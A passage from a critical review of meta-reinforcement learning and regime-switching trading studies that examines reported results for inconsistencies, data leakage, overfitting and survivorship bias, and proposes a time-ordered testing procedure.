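However, the comparison agent differed only in not receiving its previous action and reward. Both agents trained on the same days, so the experiment measures the value of those inputs, not of training on many tasks. The comparison agent also did suspiciously badly, since random orders should break even on average without trading costs. If the price limits for taking a profit and cutting a loss were equally far from the entry price, reversing every one of its orders would have earned 0.31% per day, almost three times as much as the RL² agent earned.

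Adding two hand-made patterns as features, such as three successive falls in the opening and closing prices, raised the RL² agent's average return to 0.16%. Patterns that a program found raised it to 0.23%. At the 0.05% that Shen and colleagues charge per trade, buying and selling once a day would cost 0.10%, nearly all of the original profit.

The agent also had little chance to learn a general way of adapting. Its training sets ranged from five to 90 combinations of stock and day. Duan and colleagues trained their RL² agent on 1,000 mazes, which are much less noisy than markets.

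### A learned mixture of trading rules

Shen and colleagues begin with 14 published trading rules, some of which buy recent winners and some recent losers. They select four that did well in the training data and behaved differently from one another. A network takes the last five days of returns from these four rules and divides the money among them. MAML trains the network's starting weights so that an update on ten days of data improves its allocation for the next day.

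This is meta-learning but not reinforcement learning. The researchers can calculate from recorded prices what every rule would have earned, so they can train the network on the right answer for each day. The network never has to try a rule to find out how well that rule works.

The researchers tested what happened without meta-training and without updates during use. The table shows final wealth for each unit of money invested.

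| Dataset | Full method | Random starting weights, with updates | Meta-trained weights, no updates | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE(O) | 67.44 | 16.70 | 54.70 | 2.26 |
| NYSE(N) | 7.39 | 3.77 | 3.82 | 1.24 |
| SP500 | 1.68 | 1.40 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| DJIA | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| TSE | 3.23 | 1.93 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| MSCI | 2.38 | 1.77 | 1.70 | 1.37 |

The full method came first in all six datasets, which suggests that the updates improved on the trained weights. But a network that starts from random weights is easy to beat, because it has learned almost nothing from the earlier history. Shen and colleagues did not test a network trained on that history in the ordinary way and then given the same ten-day updates, so the gain could come from any kind of earlier training.

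Fixed rules sometimes did even better. One rule finished with 1.86 on SP500, and another with 4.93 on TSE. Neither was among the four rules available to the network for that dataset.

The risk figures are also unreliable. For the DJIA, the paper reports a Sharpe ratio of 208.71, based on a yearly volatility of 1.9%. It also reports a maximum drawdown of 17.8%, but a portfolio that grows fivefold in a year with so little volatility would almost never fall that far.

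### Testing meta-training on Dow Jones stocks

Manani and He trained agents on prices from 2015 to 2022 and tested them on prices from 2023 to 2025. Their meta-trained agent is a recurrent network trained on random windows of 60 trading days. The comparison agents include a recurrent network trained on the eight years as one long sequence, and a network without memory.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Total return |
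|---|---|---|
| Meta-trained, first run | 1.63 | 110% |
| Meta-trained, average of three runs | 1.45 | 76% |
| Recurrent without meta-training, one run | 1.29 | 69% |
| No memory, one run | 1.51 | 98% |
| Equal weights | 1.37 | 70% |

Manani and He conclude that the varied training windows, not the recurrent network alone, made memory useful. The first run supports this, but it was the meta-trained agent's best. The other two had Sharpe ratios of 1.40 and 1.32, and 1.32 is below the equal-weight portfolio's ratio, although the report states that every run beat this benchmark. The average of the three runs is also below the single result of the agent without memory. The returns of the three runs had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, so a 6-point advantage over equal weights could easily be due to chance.

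Even a reliable difference between the two recurrent agents would be hard to interpret, because the meta-trained one also received its previous action and reward. Its training also repeated each 60-day window four times without clearing the agent's memory, so it could learn to remember which stocks had risen and buy them on the next pass. This skill would have been useless in the test, where each day occurred only once.

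The best results came from adding a network module that compares stocks whose prices move together. With it, the meta-trained agent averaged a Sharpe ratio of 1.66 and a return of 102%, but that improvement came from the change in architecture rather than from meta-training.

Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Trading in Fast-Changing Markets with Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, report larger gains with MAML on futures for three stock indexes. The yearly return was about 160% to 200% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the maximum drawdown was 20% to 40% lower. These are relative figures, so a 180% increase could mean a rise from 5% to 14% per year. Part of the gain could also come from the outer loop's use of PPO, a more advanced training algorithm than the baseline's simple policy gradient.

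*DoubleAdapt* (2023) points out that extensions of MAML to incoming data assume that the data used for an update come from the same distribution as the data that follow, which is false if the market changes in between.

### Other systems called "meta"

Some trading papers with "meta" in their names use methods different from meta-reinforcement learning. *MetaTrader* (Niu, Li and Li, 2022) first trains four trading policies. One imitates a trend-following strategy, another buys recent losers, a third imitates trades chosen with knowledge of later prices, and the fourth learns from rewards alone. *MetaTrader* then freezes all four, and a separate "meta-policy" chooses which one to follow based on market indicators and the policies' past results.

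The tests used stocks from the Dow (September 2007 to December 2018), Hong Kong (May 2015 to December 2021) and mainland China (2014 to 2020). Training used earlier dates in each market. On the Dow stocks, the method returned 25.6% a year, compared with 8.7% for the index. Choosing among the four policies at random earned 21.6%, and the single best policy earned 16.1%.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Random choices should earn about the average of the four policies, which can't exceed the return of the best one. Unless "best" refers to an earlier period, luck or error accounts for at least 5.5 percentage points of the random result per year, which is more than the meta-policy's 4-point lead. In the other two markets, the meta-policy had a larger lead over both alternatives. The trading procedure sells and rebuys the whole portfolio every period but includes no fees.

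*Your Offline Policy is Not Trustworthy* (2025), a preprint by Yuan, Pan and colleagues, describes a method also called MetaTrader but unrelated to the 2022 system. The method is meant to keep agents from memorizing the best trades in a historical dataset. It is closer to meta-learning than the 2022 system because it uses two levels of training, and the preprint also tests adaptation to incoming data. *MARS* (Chen, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a "meta-adaptive" controller to shift money between cautious and aggressive agents, and reports lower volatility and drawdowns with competitive returns.

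*FinRL-Meta* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) presents a software library rather than a trading method. The library turns market data into hundreds of environments for training and testing agents. An engineer could use these environments for meta-training, but the library's benchmarks do not test whether that helps.

*Meta-Learning Reinforcement Learning for Crypto-Return Prediction* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses "Meta-RL" for a scheme based on meta-rewards. A language model forecasts prices, scores its own forecasts, and then judges the quality of its scoring. The scheme improves the training signal but doesn't train the model to adapt within a new task.

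After a fee of 0.1% per trade and simulated slippage, the system earned 42% in "bull" markets and lost 8% in "bear" markets. The best competing language model earned 35% and lost 12%. These results are almost impossible to interpret because the labels don't match the price changes. Bitcoin fell by 19% during its "bullish" test period and rose by 36% during its "bearish" one. February 2025 was largely labeled "bullish" for Bitcoin but "bearish" for the other two currencies in the portfolio. The comparison also doesn't include a simple buy-and-hold strategy.

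### Why the evidence is hard to read

A market has only one history, whereas a simulator can generate thousands of independent regimes. Manani and He's agent trained on hundreds of 60-day windows from eight years of data, but only about 33 such windows fit into eight years without overlapping. Even these are not fully independent, because one crisis or boom can last for several windows. The agent's three-year test period contains about 12 such windows, and the US stock market rose by 61% during that time. Adding more stocks helps less than it seems to, because most stocks rise and fall with the market.

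Market signals are also weak. Suppose a strategy earns 0.1% per day on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, which gives an excellent yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.6. After $n$ days, the standard error of its average daily return is $1/\sqrt{n}$ percent. It therefore takes 400 trading days, or about 19 months, for a 0.1% average to be two standard errors above zero. If a regime lasts six months, it ends long before anyone can be confident that the strategy works in it.

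Researchers who try enough strategies on the same history can also find one that looks successful only by chance, which is called backtest overfitting. Over three years, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. The best of ten independent worthless strategies will have a measured ratio of 0.9 on average, and the best of 100 will average 1.4.

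Manani and He tried nine reward settings on 2023–2025, the same period they used for their main results. Shen and colleagues' datasets have been a standard test for trading rules for years. Rules that did well on them were probably more likely to be published, so even an untouched final quarter may not be a fresh test of the rules in their pool.

Survivorship bias further weakens the evidence. Manani and He chose stocks that belong to the Dow today, which excludes companies that failed or lost importance during the test, a limitation they acknowledge. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 automated trading systems, mostly based on language models. Only 50 of the studies reported splitting their data in time order, 47 reported explicit trading costs, and 48 reported controls for survivorship bias.

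### How random splitting creates false adaptation

In many areas of machine learning, researchers split their data at random into training and test sets. In meta-training on prices, a random split can make an agent appear to adapt when it is remembering its training data.

Suppose a researcher cuts US stock prices from 2015 to 2022 into windows of 60 trading days with random starting dates, then randomly assigns some to training and others to testing. One test window runs from 2 March to 26 May 2020. It includes the pandemic crash, which reached its lowest point on 23 March, and the start of the recovery. A training window runs from 16 March to 9 June, so 50 of its days are also in the test window. With 500 training windows, about 30 would overlap this test window.

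The agent has already trained on the recovery. When it experiences the first weeks of the crash in the test, it only has to recognize the date from the pattern of prices to buy stocks on 23 March. Its returns then look like those of an agent that needed three weeks to adapt to a new regime.

Removing the overlapping windows isn't enough. A window from July 2020 could still teach the agent that the market recovered quickly and that technology companies led the recovery, which no trader knew in March.

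In their test across markets, Shen and colleagues trained a network on four datasets, including NYSE(N), which covers 1985 to 2010, and tested it on TSE, which covers Canadian stocks from 1994 to 1998. The network finished with about 150 times its initial wealth on TSE, but it could have learned from the training data which kinds of rule worked in New York during and after the test period. Their tests within a single market avoid this problem by training on earlier data and testing on later data.

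A better test keeps everything in time order:

1. The researcher chooses the stocks from an index as it stood on 31 December 2018, including companies that later failed.
2. Meta-training uses only windows that end by that date. The researcher then uses 2019 to choose all settings and fixes them.
3. The agent passes once through 2020, paying realistic trading costs. It may update its memory or weights, but only with data that a trader would have had at the time.
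4. The researcher moves all the dates forward by one year and repeats the process, so that each year serves as a test before it enters training.
5. Several training runs show how much the results depend on chance.

A trading study should also include two comparison agents. A network with the same inputs and size, trained in the ordinary way on the same data and then updated during the test, would show whether meta-training helps. A copy of the meta-trained agent with its memory or updates reset every day would show whether adaptation helps. If this copy earns as much as the original, the profit came from what the agent knew before the test. The researcher should also date the regime changes by a rule chosen in advance and compare returns in the first weeks after each one. An adaptive agent's advantage should grow as it gets more evidence about the new regime.

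### Explicit regime switching

A simpler alternative is to train a separate strategy for each kind of market and switch between them. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (Asadi and Safabakhsh, 2026) describes two ways this can fail. The system can detect changes too slowly and keep using an unsuitable strategy, or react too quickly and switch because of noise.

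Suppose one of two strategies earns 0.1% per day on average and the other loses 0.1%, and they swap roles every 120 trading days. Each strategy's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% and are independent of the other's. The system always uses the strategy that did better over a recent window, and each switch costs 0.1%.

| Window | Share of days with the right strategy | Average time between switches | Daily return before costs | Daily return after costs |
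|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 62% | 5 days | 0.024% | 0.004% |
| 60 days | 68% | 25 days | 0.036% | 0.032% |
| 250 days | 53% | 35 days | 0.007% | 0.004% |

The system loses most of its profit to trading costs with the 5-day window, and with the 250-day window it usually judges the strategies by regimes that have ended. Even the best of the three windows yields less than a third of the 0.1% that perfect knowledge would give. A meta-trained agent faces the same noise, though it might learn a suitable compromise from its training data.

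A designer can also tell a single agent which regime is likely, instead of switching between strategies. Raj (2025) does this in *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization*, using probabilities from a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a system that moves between unobserved states. The best agent's reported final wealth is about 2 quadrillion dollars, compared with 43 dollars for an equally weighted portfolio. The agent's figure is several times the wealth of all the world's households, so the simulation can't be realistic. The only agent without regime information also used a different training algorithm, so the study can't isolate the effect of that information. Returns also did not differ significantly between regimes ($p = 0.077$).

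Asadi and Safabakhsh try to avoid hasty switches by looking further back. Their system finds the three past periods most similar to the present. A language model then examines how five trading agents performed in those periods and selects one of the agents. They tested the system once in each of three markets, with 30 assets per market. The table shows total returns.

| Market | Range of the five agents | Reported "best fixed" agent | Best agent of the last five days | Selection from similar periods |
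|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrencies | 54% to 76% | 68% | 69% | 71% |
| Stocks | 29% to 38% | 26% | 33% | 34% |
| Currencies | 1.8% to 4.3% | 3.2% | −0.4% | 4.3% |

In the currency market, choosing the agent with the best recent results lost money even though all five agents made a profit, as could happen if the switches followed noise. The benefit of using similar periods is less certain because the "best fixed" returns match none of the five agents, although a fixed agent must be one of them. For stocks, the "best fixed" return is even lower than the worst agent's. The system earned the same as the best individual agent in currencies and less than the best agent in each of the other two markets. The result also depended heavily on the language model. The currency portfolio lost 0.3% and 5.4% when two other models were used instead.
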